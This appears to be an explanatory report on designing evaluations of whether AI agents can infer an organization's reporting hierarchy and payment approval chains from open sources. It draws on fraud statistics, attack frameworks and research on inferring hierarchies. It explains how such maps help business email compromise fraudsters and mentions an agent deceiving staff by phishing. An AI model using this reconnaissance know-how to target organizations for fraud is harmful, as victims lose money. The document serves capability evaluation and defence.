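# Testing whether AI agents can work out an organization's hierarchy and approval chains from open sources

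## Approval chains, open sources and why AI evaluators might test for them

An organization's reporting hierarchy is the tree that links each employee to a direct manager, with the chief executive at the top. An approval chain is the ordered list of people who must consent to a given type of payment or access request. Employees can look both up in internal charts, policies and software. An outsider has to piece them together from what the organization, its staff and its business partners publish, and sometimes from leaked documents. Recruiters, sales teams and journalists do this as part of their jobs, and people preparing a fraud do it too.

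An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search and a browser. To map an organization's hierarchy and approval chains, it would work mostly from publicly or commercially available information. Conclusions drawn from collecting and analysing such information are called open-source intelligence (OSINT), a term unrelated to open-source software. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help cause serious harm. Mapping approval chains is a candidate for such a test because of what a fraudster could do with the map, which depends on how organizations guard their money.

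### How organizations control payments and access

Few organizations let one person approve a large payment, send it and enter it in the books. Accountants call the rules that prevent this internal controls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, sets out standards for them in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually called the Green Book. The standards bind only federal executive agencies, though GAO notes that state and local governments and nonprofits may adopt them. They also follow the framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which many companies use, so the main ideas apply to business even where the details differ.

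Control starts with delegation of authority, the internal rules that set who may approve what and up to what amount. Management should give each key role only the authority its work requires, according to GAO, and the person in that role can delegate authority to the roles below. In many companies, the result is a table of limits under which a department head can approve purchases up to one amount, the finance chief can approve up to a larger amount, and anything above that goes to the board.

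Separation of duties means that different people authorize a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the assets involved, as GAO recommends. When a company pays an invoice, for instance, the manager who ordered the goods might approve the bill, a clerk in accounts payable (the office that pays suppliers) might enter it, and someone in treasury might release the money. GAO acknowledges that employees can defeat this arrangement by colluding. It also acknowledges that a small office may have too few people to separate the duties, in which case management has to find another safeguard.

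Riskier transactions can require a second approval, or consent from several levels or units. Another check is the call-back, in which an employee who receives a request to change a supplier's bank details contacts the supplier through a different channel before acting on it, typically by phoning a number already on file. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a public notice about payment fraud, similarly advises using a secondary channel or two-factor authentication to verify requests to change account information.

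Access to systems and records works much the same way. Management limits it to authorized people and holds them accountable for what they do with it. Someone who wants to see payroll data may need approval from both their direct manager and whoever is responsible for the data.

According to GAO's Green Book, management can communicate an authorization by signature or by attaching it to an employee's credentials in a computer system, and should review those credentials regularly. The definitive record of an approval chain may therefore sit in software settings that outsiders can't see, and it may change without any public trace. This matters for anyone designing a test, because a job title on a website is evidence about the chain but doesn't establish who can approve a given payment.

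### What a fraudster gains from the map

Business email compromise is fraud in which someone poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to get an employee to make or redirect a payment. The fraudster may break into a real mailbox or only imitate one. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) extends the definition beyond email to phone numbers and virtual meeting applications.

Every control described above relies on employees telling a legitimate request from a false one, and they judge legitimacy largely by the approval chain. A request should come from somebody entitled to make it, go to somebody whose job is to act on it, and concern a sum within the sender's limits. A fraudster who knows the chain can avoid mistakes that would give a false request away. Separation of duties offers limited help here because it is mainly meant to stop a dishonest employee. Several honest employees can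 still pass a false invoice along if each assumes that a colleague has checked it. A call-back is much harder to get past with organizational knowledge alone, because it tests the channel rather than the plausibility of the story.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims and publishes annual totals for this crime. The last column below is losses divided by complaints.

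| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Only investment fraud cost victims more than business email compromise in 2025, at $8.65 billion. The average complaint across all types that year involved about $20,700, roughly a sixth of the average for business email compromise. A broader count in the FBI notice, which adds law-enforcement reports and filings by financial institutions, puts business email compromise at 305,033 incidents and $55.5 billion in "exposed" losses worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023.

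The totals don't show how much of this money fraudsters obtained by knowing someone's approval chain. They include only incidents that victims chose to report, as the news site CyberScoop points out, so the true losses are unknown. They also combine very different crimes. In one 2025 case described by the FBI, a city government office in Oregon reported a loss of more than $6 million, which its bank later recalled. In another, an elderly person buying a property in Missouri received false wire instructions for $1.3 million in the name of the title company. Both cases count as business email compromise, although only the city has an approval chain.

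Some of this fraud also seems to need very little research. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that Microsoft found in August 2026. The senders posed as top executives and told accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000, supporting the demand with an invented email thread between the chief executive and a software supplier. As described, the scam required an executive's name and a way to reach the people who pay bills, but not the company's signing limits or the name of a second approver. Knowing more about the company might make such emails succeed more often or let the senders plausibly ask for more money, but this campaign isn't evidence either way.

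The FBI figures are also a poor measure of the part AI plays. In 2025, 135 of the complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of the total. FBI staff label a complaint "AI related" when it refers to AI, so somebody must first have noticed or suspected its use. Victims may notice an odd voice on the phone, but they can't see how the caller found out whom to ring. Microsoft had the emails from the August campaign and saw signs of AI in the templates, but even it could not establish how much of the content AI had produced.

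### Where the knowledge fits in an attack

Reconnaissance, in which an attacker gathers information about the target, is the first of seven stages in the cyberattack chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The later stages are weaponization (preparing the means of attack), delivery, exploitation of a weakness, installation of a foothold, command and control from a distance, and actions on objectives, such as theft. The model fits computer break-ins better than payment fraud. A fraudster who only impersonates an executive has nothing to install and no machine to control remotely, so most of the work is finding out about the target and writing to it.

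Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use this chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to decide what AI evaluators should test. They argue that the main danger is that AI could reduce the money, time or rare skill needed for the hardest stages of an attack. They looked for those bottlenecks in past attacks and concluded that evaluators had paid much attention to the exploitation of software flaws and too little to reconnaissance, among other phases. Working out an organization's approval chain takes a person's time, and a fraudster will spend that time only where the likely haul justifies it. If an agent could do the same research for a few dollars, smaller organizations would become worth studying too. Whether an agent can do so needs to be tested, and the argument also assumes that fraudsters gain from close study, which the August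 campaign leaves open.

MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains a more detailed public knowledge base of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. The reconnaissance tactic includes techniques for collecting details of an organization's infrastructure and staff, some of which involve direct contact with the target. The most relevant technique here is *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020), which covers department names, details of business operations, and the roles and responsibilities of key employees. It has four narrower entries, on physical locations, business relationships, business tempo (such as working hours and the timing of purchases) and roles.

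The last of these, Identify Roles, covers who the key personnel are and, in the wording of MITRE ATT&CK, "what data/resources they have access to". This is close to the access half of an approval chain, although having access to a system is different from being able to grant it to others. Authority to approve payments does not appear in this entry or its parent. The extortion group LAPSUS$ gathered detailed knowledge of team structures inside a target, and the espionage group Kimsuky collected organization hierarchies. In a campaign that researchers named Operation Wocao, the attackers chose people by their organizational roles and privileges, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Identity Information*. These cases show that attackers look for hierarchies and privileges, but ATT&CK offers only related evidence that they look for approval chains in the strict sense.

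Definitions of "open sources" also differ. MITRE ATT&CK classifies anything paid or private as a closed source, so a commercial business directory is closed there but counts as OSINT under the definition given earlier. Leaked material is harder still to classify. The group Scattered Spider has used data from earlier breaches to find the names of employees it could deceive. An evaluator has to specify which of these sources an agent may use, because a score that includes leaked files measures something different from a score on public web pages.

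According to the MITRE ATT&CK entries, preventive controls can't easily stop this kind of information gathering because it happens outside the organization's own systems. Their advice is to limit how much sensitive data outsiders can get. Detection is also difficult, because the target can't see much of the activity and the rest looks like ordinary traffic. This may be the best reason to measure the ability in a controlled test, since victims' reports can't show how good agents are at gathering this information.

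### Capability, propensity and uplift

A test of an agent can measure three different things, and a single score can easily blur them.

Capability is whether the system can do the task. Evaluators try to draw out its best performance, and they have to distinguish refusals from failures, because an agent that declines to name a company's approvers may still be able to identify them.

Propensity is how often the system complies when asked to work out a hierarchy or approval chain, and whether it looks for this information unasked. A recruiter and a thief may type the same request, so the refusal rate depends heavily on the wording and the user's stated purpose. A highly capable model that often refuses differs from one with low capability, partly because a later version of the capable model might refuse less.

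Uplift is how much better or more cheaply a person does a task with the AI system than with the tools already available. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out attacks that used to be beyond their skill, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and number of attacks. Their proposed measures include the time a task takes compared with a human or non-AI baseline, the success rate, the expertise the user still needs, and how well the system repeats the task across many targets.

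An agent with the same capability score can give different users different amounts of uplift. Suppose an agent correctly names the approver for six payments out of ten. It adds no accuracy for an experienced investigator who also gets six using a search engine, but it adds a lot for a beginner who would have got two. If the agent needs ten minutes where the investigator needs a day, it also adds a lot for anyone with a long list of targets, experienced or not. To measure uplift, evaluators would have to test people as well as agents on the same questions and time them both.

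There appears to be no standard test of any of this for approval chains. A developer who wanted to write one would first have to decide what it should measure, because the right answer could be a person's name, a job title, a position in the hierarchy, or the sum above which somebody else has to sign. An agent could get one of these right and the rest wrong.

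## What is to be measured: rank, reporting line, authority and approval

A test of whether an agent can work out who is in charge has to distinguish four facts. Rank is how high a person stands in the organization. A reporting line connects a person to their direct manager. Authority is what a person may approve, and up to what amount. An approval chain is a rule that determines who must consent to a given type of request for a given amount.

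### Four definitions

Reporting lines have the cleanest definition. *Organizational Chart Inference* (Zhang, Yu and Lv, 2015) describes a company's chart as a rooted tree, $T = (N, L, r)$, where $N$ is the set of employees, $L$ is the set of supervision links from managers to their subordinates, and $r$ is the chief executive at the root. Everyone else has exactly one direct manager, so a company of $n$ people has $n - 1$ links. Following the links upward from any employee leads to the chief executive. The paper's method infers this tree from a company's internal social network, but the definition does not depend on the type of evidence.

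The tree also gives everyone a rank. If $m(u)$ is the direct manager of employee $u$, then the level of $u$ is

$$c(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \text{ is the chief executive,} \\ c(m(u)) + 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A larger level number means a lower position. Reporting lines determine everyone's level, but knowing the levels isn't enough to work out who reports to whom, because a person at level 3 could report to anyone at level 2.

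"Rank" can also mean something closer to a pay grade. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) estimates from online résumés that US public companies have about ten layers on average, where a layer is a group of jobs with similar complexity, tasks and responsibilities. A person's layer can differ from their depth in the tree. A chief executive's assistant and the finance chief are both one link below the root, but nobody would put them in the same layer. Anyone asking about rank therefore has to specify which meaning they intend. Below, "level" means depth in the tree.

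Authority doesn't follow from rank or reporting line. Moffett and Lupu (1999), in *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control*, distinguish a position, which is a named slot with one occupant, from a role, which is a set of rights and duties. The duty to supervise the people immediately below is inseparable from the position and usually defines the organization chart. Other duties, such as running an activity or reviewing it, can move to a different position without changing the chart. The right to approve a payment can move in the same way.

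The approval chain can be written as a function, $f(t, x) = S$, where $t$ is the type of request, $x$ is the amount and $S$ is the set of positions whose consent is needed. Real chains usually also have an order, which can be tested separately. The function also clears up an ambiguity in the word "authority", since someone who "can approve invoices" may be able to approve them alone or may be one of several people who all have to agree.

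### Larkfield, an invented company

Larkfield has ten people. Its controller runs the accounts, its treasurer looks after cash and bank accounts, and its payables clerk enters suppliers' invoices. It has four approval rules:

- Invoices up to $10,000 need the purchasing head and the controller.
- Larger invoices need the purchasing head, the controller and the chief financial officer (CFO).
- Changes to a supplier's bank details need the treasurer.
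- Access to the finance system needs the controller.

| Position | Reports to | Level | Must consent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (CEO) | nobody | 1 | nothing |
| Chief financial officer (CFO) | CEO | 2 | invoices above $10,000 |
| Chief operating officer (COO) | CEO | 2 | nothing |
| Chief technology officer (CTO) | CEO | 2 | nothing |
| Controller | CFO | 3 | all invoices; access to the finance system |
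| Treasurer | CFO | 3 | changes to supplier bank details |
| Plant manager | COO | 3 | nothing |
| Purchasing head | COO | 3 | all invoices |
| IT manager | CTO | 3 | nothing |
| Payables clerk | Controller | 4 | nothing |

Suppose an agent knows only the level of each person at Larkfield. Each of the five people at level 3 could report to any of three executives, and the clerk could report to any of those five, so $3^5 \times 5 = 1{,}215$ different charts fit those levels, and only one of them is correct.

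Suppose the agent has that chart, with all nine links correct. Strictly speaking, the chart rules out none of the $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ possible sets of approvers among ten people for any one type of request. Common sense rules out most of them, since few people would expect the plant manager to control access to the finance system. But common sense draws on knowledge of companies in general, and it is sometimes wrong about Larkfield. The purchasing head helps approve large invoices there and the CEO doesn't, but an agent that assumes requests climb the reporting line would send a large invoice from the clerk to the controller, the CFO and the CEO. The treasurer approves changes of bank details, but the same assumption leads to the controller. An agent might well also wrongly name the IT manager as the person who grants access to the finance system, because IT runs the machines.

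The reporting line is a bad guide to approval chains because separation of duties works best when the people who check each other don't share a boss. The purchasing head and the controller sit in different branches of the org chart, and the only manager above both is the CEO. The better a company separates its duties, the more its approval chains tend to cross between branches.

Rank is also a poor guide. Three of Larkfield's four approvers are at level 3, below a COO and a CTO who approve nothing on the list. The CEO appears in none of the rules, which is ordinary delegation. As Moffett and Lupu describe it, managers who delegate an activity give up their immediate power to carry it out but keep the right to take the delegation back. Larkfield's CEO could rewrite the rules but is not an approver under them. The senders of the fraudulent emails that Microsoft found in August 2026 posed as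 top executives. At Larkfield, a sender who posed as the CEO would be using the name of someone whose approval no invoice needs, though the clerk might not dare to say so.

Larkfield is a toy example, but rank also failed to determine rights in at least one real organization. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes how Dresdner Bank decided which employees could do what in more than 60 computer applications. The bank combined an employee's official position, such as clerk or regional manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst. It had 65 positions and 368 functions, which allow 23,920 combinations. It used about 1,300 of them, an average of 20 per position, so an outsider who knew only an employee's rank would typically have had many combinations to choose from. For some applications, the employee's branch or department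 also mattered. The system governed what people could do in software, and only part of that was approval, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how hard it is to infer approval chains.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Many people have two bosses. If Larkfield's IT manager also answered to the CFO for the finance system, the company would have ten links among ten people and its chart would no longer be a tree. A test can treat the link to the boss named in the personnel records as the reporting line and record the other as a secondary link. It shouldn't mark an agent wrong for giving the secondary link unless the question clearly specified the reporting line.

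Absences are a bigger problem because they change the answer temporarily, sometimes for only a week. Moffett and Lupu suggest letting an absent employee's immediate superior take emergency actions, which somebody else reviews afterwards. They also mention the cruder solution of leaving a password in an envelope in the desk drawer. At Larkfield, if the CFO covers for a sick controller, a large invoice that normally needs approval from three people needs only two, because the CFO approves it twice. At Dresdner Bank, an employee could hold up to four roles, for example while a colleague was ill, and had the rights of all of them at once. Schaad and colleagues note that the bank's system had no rules for standing in, and that one person covering for two others might break the separation of duties. An answer key therefore needs to include deputies, or at least state that the question assumes nobody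 is absent.

Sometimes the approver isn't on the chart. A group of companies may process all its invoices in a shared service centre, or pay a contractor to do it. Moffett and Lupu allow for both, since responsibility for an activity can go to another part of the organization or outside it. Dresdner Bank had hundreds of consultants, freelancers and temporary staff at a time who did not appear in its personnel database, and its access-control staff assigned applications to them directly. The set $S$ can therefore include people who are missing from $N$, and an agent that finds only employees will miss them, however well it reconstructs the chart.

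An evaluator who takes the correct answers from an organization's software has to check what that software leaves out. A finance system's settings might show, for example, that any invoice above $10,000 is blocked until the CFO approves it. But Dresdner Bank's system could not express a limit such as "may sign contracts up to 100,000 Deutschmarks", so a copy of every setting would still have lacked the signing limits. Its access rights were numbers, such as 203 for creating a customer account, and only the administrator of each application knew what they meant. The bank was planning to replace the system, and newer systems may well record limits.

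Moffett and Lupu point out that access systems permit many actions that violate the organization's own policy, which is why so many incidents of computer misuse count as "abuse of authority". An approval chain can therefore have three versions: the one in the written policy, the one the software enforces and the one people follow. For example, Larkfield's controller might always check privately with the CEO before signing anything above $50,000, even though none of the rules mention the CEO. A fraudster would care most about that habit, but an evaluator can document the written policy far more easily. A score against the policy could therefore understate or overstate how useful an agent's findings would be in a fraud.

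Job changes are the most common problem and the easiest to handle. Dresdner Bank's system took in new personnel data every night, and Schaad and colleagues describe an organization in continuous change. The layers of a hierarchy change much more slowly. Ewens and Giroud found that only 18% of the companies in their sample changed their number of layers between 2016 and 2023. That figure describes company structure and doesn't measure how often people change jobs, but it suggests storing the answers in two parts. One part records which positions report to which and which position approves what. The other records who holds each position, with dates. When Larkfield's treasurer leaves, the bank-details rule stays the same and only the name changes. An agent that gives the old treasurer's name has made a much smaller mistake than one that names the IT manager.

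### What different sources can show

Official definitions don't help much in deciding which sources an agent may use. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines two overlapping categories in its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). Information counts as publicly available if the public can reach it online or get it by subscription or purchase. Commercially available information is of a type that companies customarily sell, lease or license to the public or to non-governmental buyers. A paid business directory fits both descriptions. Read literally, the definition of publicly available information would also seem to cover a stolen file posted on an open website. For a test, it is more useful to ask how the information became public.

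Companies publish some of this information when they introduce their executives and advertise vacancies, and employees do so when they post their work histories. These sources are good for names, titles and approximate rank. They sometimes give a reporting line, as when a company advertises for a treasurer who will report to the CFO. But they are incomplete. In Ewens and Giroud's data, the résumés covered 49% of the headcount at the median company, which probably understates the coverage because the headcount includes temporary staff and employees outside the US. Ewens and Giroud suspect that managers are more likely than others to keep a profile. If so, the gaps will mostly be among people like Larkfield's payables clerk. Employees also write their own titles. The average company had 1,033 different ones, which Ewens and Giroud grouped into 259 roles. A title may also overstate the job,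 as when a "Director of Customer Service" manages very little.

Other information is public because the law requires it, and this can include the limits of an official's authority. In US federal purchasing, a contracting officer can bind the government to a contract only within the limits of the authority they have received. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-1 Authority* requires that information on those limits be readily available to the public, so this is a rare case in which an outsider is entitled to know how much an official may sign for. The requirement covers contracts, however, and doesn't settle who approves the invoices that follow. The regulation's *FAR Overhaul* places contracting authority in a different subpart, so anyone building a test on this requirement should check which wording was in force on the date in question.

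Public bodies also release staff charts, and an evaluator may have to look up whether they do so under a law or only a policy. The UK Cabinet Office's *Organogram of Staff Roles & Salaries* (2026) has columns for grade, pay scale and the senior post to which each group of junior staff reports, but none for what anyone may approve. One row covers eight associate commercial specialists in a single grade, all under one senior post. According to *A Guide to the junior-staff datasheet*, the reporting line leaves out any junior intermediary between a group and the senior person. If Larkfield published its chart this way and classed its controller as junior, the clerk would appear to report straight to the CFO, and an agent that copied the file accurately would get the clerk's manager wrong.

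Data brokers sell compiled records about people and their jobs. These records can cover far more employees than a company's own website, and some include labels such as "purchasing decision-maker" that look like statements about authority but may be the broker's own guesses. ODNI tells intelligence agencies to make reasonable efforts to trace where commercial data originally came from and to check it for underlying biases or inferences. The origin of a label matters even more to an evaluator, because an agent that repeats a broker's label has inferred nothing itself, yet it will score well if the answer key came from the same broker.

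Leaked material can contain what a private company would never publish, including a table of signing limits or the emails in which people apply it. For a company like Larkfield, it is the most likely place to find the $10,000 threshold stated explicitly. But a leaked policy may be years old, and a few leaked emails show only how the company handled a few payments. An agent that is allowed to use leaks may be able to look up an approval chain instead of inferring it, so evaluators should report results with and without leaks separately.

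### The skills inside the task

Anyone who sets out to draw Larkfield's chart and fill in its rules from outside has to do six different things:

1. List the people who work there and the positions they hold.
2. Tell namesakes apart. Two people with one name can merge into a fictitious employee with two jobs, and one person with two profiles can turn into two employees.
3. Rank people, allowing for the fact that the same title means different things at different companies.
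4. Link each person to a direct manager.
5. Infer authority: what each position may approve, up to what amount, and together with whom.
6. Recognize what the sources can't settle.

Mistakes early in the list cause later ones. An agent that never finds Larkfield's controller will also miss the links from the CFO to the controller and from the controller to the clerk. It will probably fail on three of the four rules as well, unless it reasons that a company of this kind must have a controller and names the position without the person. A test that scores only the finished approval chain can't distinguish this failure from a failure to understand how companies approve payments. That is a good reason to test each skill separately and to supply the correct staff list for some of the later questions.

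The last skill is easy to leave out and may matter most. If the $10,000 threshold doesn't appear in any source outside Larkfield, then "above some amount, the CFO probably has to sign too" is a better answer than any figure. An agent that guesses $10,000 may be right, since it is a plausible round number, but a test that rewards the guess would measure how typical Larkfield is. Evaluators need some questions whose right answer is that the information isn't in the available sources, and they can only write those questions if they know what the sources contain.

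### What the test should leave out

A test of this ability can also end up measuring related skills, most of which have separate entries in MITRE ATT&CK. One is profiling individuals. The group Star Blizzard researched potential victims' interests and their social or professional contacts, which would be just as useful if the victims had no employer. Volt Typhoon identified key network and IT staff at the organizations it was targeting, and HEXANE identified executives, human-resources staff and IT staff. Both groups were sorting people by their place in an organization, which is much closer to the ability being tested. An agent mapping Larkfield needs to know who the treasurer is but not what the treasurer's hobbies are, so a test can give no credit for personal details.

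Network scanning is easier to separate from working out hierarchy and approval chains. In ATT&CK, active scanning means probing a target's infrastructure with network traffic, which produces information about machines. Larkfield's approval rules don't depend on which servers it runs, and an agent could be very good at one task and very bad at the other.

Deceptive messages are harder to exclude from the test, because deception is also a way of gathering information. The ATT&CK entry on identifying roles includes both reading what is already online and asking the target directly through phishing. An agent that tricked Larkfield's clerk into explaining the invoice rules would have shown that it can deceive a clerk. For a score to reflect inference from open sources, the test has to forbid any contact with the organization or its staff and end before the agent writes anything to them.

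## Inferring hierarchies from data before language models

Long before language models could search the web, computer scientists wrote programs for parts of this task: finding an organization's employees, distinguishing people with the same name, ranking people and linking them to their managers. None of the studies below covers authority or approval chains. They are still relevant to a test designer because many of their tasks and measures can be reused, and because several of their best scores depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the data.

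### Ranking Enron's staff from their email

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after a financial fraud. In 2002 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released about 619,000 emails from the mailboxes of 158 Enron employees. Companies rarely let outsiders study their internal mail, so this collection became the standard material for research on hierarchies.

Rowe, Creamer and colleagues (2007), in *Automated Social Hierarchy Detection through Email Network Analysis*, tried to rank the 54 staff of one Enron trading division without using message content. Their program counted each person's emails and measured how quickly colleagues replied, on the assumption that people answer important colleagues faster. It also looked for groups in which everyone had emailed everyone else. It combined these and other measures into a "social score" from 0 to 100. The head of the division came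 first with 76. Two administrative assistants came second and third, probably because of the mail they handled for their boss, while two vice presidents came 17th and 24th.

Rowe and colleagues compared this ranking with the official chart by eye and gave no accuracy figure. They concluded that the program reliably identifies the two or three most important people. They acknowledged clear differences further down, but took them as insight into a "true social hierarchy" that the official chart doesn't show. That may be right, but under this interpretation no difference from the chart could count as an error. A user who finds the result inaccurate can also adjust the weight of each measure until the correct people rank highest, but only if the user already knows who those people are.

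Later researchers did calculate accuracy, in one case on only 142 pairs of superiors and subordinates. Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues (2012) built a much larger set of correct answers for *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy* by searching the emails for attached organization charts and transcribing them by hand. The set contains 1,518 employees, 2,155 direct links between managers and subordinates, and 13,724 pairs in which one person is above the other, directly or through other managers. A hierarchy in which everyone had at most one manager would have fewer than 1,518 direct links, so the combined charts must give some employees more than one manager.

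For each pair, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the superior was the person who had exchanged email with more people, a measure called degree centrality. This simple rule was right for 83.88% of the pairs, where tossing a coin would get 50%. They compared it with methods that judge rank from the wording of emails. Those methods need two people to have written to each other, which was true of only 2,640 pairs. A program that got all of those right and guessed the other 11,084 would have an accuracy of

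$$\frac{2{,}640 + 11{,}084/2}{13{,}724} \approx 59.6\%.$$

Most of the gap between 84% and 60% therefore comes from coverage. On pairs who had emailed each other, counting contacts was right 87.58% of the time, against 82.37% for a program that used telltale phrases from earlier research. A language-model agent wouldn't have the same limit, because it could also read what a third person wrote about either member of a pair.

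The 84% accuracy also depends on whose mail was in the collection. Investigators chose 158 mailboxes for their relevance to the legal case, and the mailbox owners tended to be senior. The owners also have the most recorded contacts, because their mailboxes are complete and other employees appear only as their correspondents. The rule was right for 93.75% of the pairs containing one mailbox owner and one other employee, which made up nearly half of all pairs. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs works out to about 75%.

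This task is narrower than inferring a whole hierarchy, because the program is told that one person in each pair is above the other. At Larkfield, that is true of 16 of the 45 possible pairs. The test would exclude the other 29, such as the controller and the purchasing head, so it couldn't detect whether a program wrongly placed one person in such a pair above the other.

Results from Enron may also not apply well to other organizations. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, object that the company was unusually dysfunctional and that the mailboxes belonged mostly to upper management. They cite earlier research suggesting that Enron's employees paid less attention to formal positions when communicating as the crisis grew.

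In *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures*, Nurek and Michalski (2020) used email records without the text to sort 130 people at Enron and 154 office staff at a Polish manufacturer into senior managers, lower managers and regular staff. At the manufacturer, 134 of the 154 were regular staff, so a program that labeled everyone as regular staff would be 87% accurate without identifying any managers.

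Nurek and Michalski therefore used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a given level, precision $P$ is the share of people the program placed there who belong there, and recall $R$ is the share of people who belong there that the program found. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either of them is low. Averaging F1 over the levels gives a handful of managers as much weight as the whole regular workforce. The best standard classifier scored 0.64 at Enron and 0.47 at the manufacturer, where random answers would score 0.33 and 0.24 respectively. With only two groups, managers and everyone else, the best scores rose to 0.82 and 0.78. These programs had learned from employees whose levels were already known, and an outsider may not have that data. The manufacturer's managers weren't always at the centre of its email network, and Nurek and Michalski suggest that some may have communicated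 in other ways or had support staff write for them.

### Working from public profiles

An outsider normally can't see a company's email. In *Organization Mining Using Online Social Networks*, Fire, Puzis and Elovici (2013) asked whether Facebook friendships could be used instead. They collected the public profiles of about 17,000 people who named one of six technology companies as their employer. They ranked the people at each company by several measures of how central they were in the friendship network, then looked up the jobs of the top 20 on Facebook, LinkedIn and elsewhere on the web.

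The best measure was closeness, which is high for people who can reach everyone else through few intermediate friends. On average, 76% of the 20 employees with the highest closeness were managers, compared with about 31% of all the employees whose jobs the researchers could establish. Of the managers found this way, 40% had not stated their position on Facebook. However, "manager" included anyone from a team leader to a vice president, and the results varied widely. At a small hardware company, only 30% of the top 20 were managers, compared with 24% of all the employees with known jobs there.

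At one of the largest companies the score was 100%, but judging by the published counts, it covers 16 people and excludes four whose jobs the researchers couldn't determine. Inference from friendships would have been most useful for people like those four. An evaluator who takes correct answers from the web will have the same problem, because the easiest answers to check are the ones an agent could have looked up instead of inferring.

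Fire and colleagues also trained programs to classify every employee as a manager or not. At the large company with the perfect score, the best program was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the more common answer. At the small hardware company, no program beat that simple strategy.

Fire and colleagues also divided each network into clusters of friends and named each cluster after the jobs and locations of most of its identifiable members. Some clusters matched branches or divisions, one was a start-up the company had acquired, and one was an amateur sports team. They had no official charts to check the clusters against, so this evidence is only qualitative. They did not try to infer who reported to whom.

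The studies described so far all began with people who had been identified as employees or had said they were. In *Panning for Gold*, Edwards, Larson and colleagues tested the earlier step of finding employees. They collected 3,753 Twitter accounts connected to 17 law firms and tried to separate staff from clients, competitors and other followers. They took the correct answers from the staff pages on the firms' websites and withheld those pages from the program. A test of agents needs the same precaution, because otherwise an agent could look up the answers instead of inferring them.

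On average, the program found 90% of the confirmed employees (recall 0.9), and 58% of the accounts it labelled as employees were correct (precision 0.58). The average F1 was 0.65. This precision is much better than chance, because only 20 of the 3,753 accounts belonged to confirmed employees and a random selection would have been right about once in 190 tries. But 20 employees is a very small number to test on. Edwards and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and tested the program on each in turn, so each part contained about two confirmed employees. Some of the apparent errors may have been recent arrivals missing from the staff page.

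Their next experiment tested whether a program could tell if two profiles on different social networks belonged to the same person. Of 8,402 pairs of profiles, 89 were true matches. The program's AUC was 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen true match would score higher than a randomly chosen false pair 96% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Yet its precision was only 0.64, its recall 0.46 and its F1 0.51. When false pairs outnumber true ones by more than 90 to 1, even a small share of high-scoring false pairs is enough to lower all three measures. Reporting lines pose the same problem, because almost no pairs of employees are manager and subordinate.

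Edwards and colleagues also interviewed six professional testers whom companies hire to try to deceive their staff. The testers listed a person's position in the company structure among the things they need for an attack, whether by email, by phone or in person. This is some evidence that knowing the hierarchy helps attackers, although the testers did not list payment authority. They said they choose targets mainly to avoid people who are hard to fool, such as IT and security staff, which takes only a rough idea of who works where. Even when software gathered the information, they spent much of their time checking it. An agent that produced a map quickly but with many errors might therefore save them less time than its speed suggests.

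Rank can also be inferred from online résumés. Ewens and Giroud rank jobs by how people move between them. If employees of a company often go from job A to job B but rarely back, B probably ranks higher. Jobs that people seem to move between sideways form a layer. Ewens and Giroud checked the results against job titles, the expected pyramid shape and a few companies whose layers were known. But another version of their paper, with 18.1 million employees instead of 7 million, finds an average of six layers rather than ten. This suggests that the number depends heavily on the data and method, so it would be a poor reference answer for a test. Neither version identifies anyone's manager.

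### Rebuilding a whole chart

The most impressive result on reporting lines comes from data that no outsider would have. Zhang and colleagues studied Microsoft's internal Yammer, a social network where employees follow one another, join groups and post messages. Their data covered more than 100,000 employees, and they checked their results against the company's actual organization chart for June 2014. They ran their experiments on a sample of employees who appeared in both the Yammer data and the chart, but did not disclose the sample's size. The program started with the complete staff list and the chief executive's identity, and had to infer everyone else's manager in three steps.

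It began by assigning levels. On Yammer, the average probability that an employee followed people above them was 31.9%, against 11.2% for people below. The program therefore penalizes any arrangement in which people follow colleagues at their own level or lower. If $u$ follows $v$, and $c$ is a person's level number, the penalty is

$$\max\{c(v) - c(u) + 1,\ 0\}.$$

If Larkfield's clerk, at level 4, follows the CFO, at level 2, the penalty is zero. If the CFO follows the clerk, the penalty is 3. The program assigns levels to minimize the total penalty, subject to two main restrictions. Nobody may rank below a colleague with fewer followers, and the average level number must reach a set minimum so that the chart isn't too flat. The first restriction is so strong that, in effect, the program ranks everybody by number of followers and decides where to divide the ranking into levels.

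Next, the program scored every possible link between a manager and a subordinate one level below. The score gave equal weight to seven kinds of connection, including following each other, having followers in common, belonging to the same groups and replying to each other's posts.

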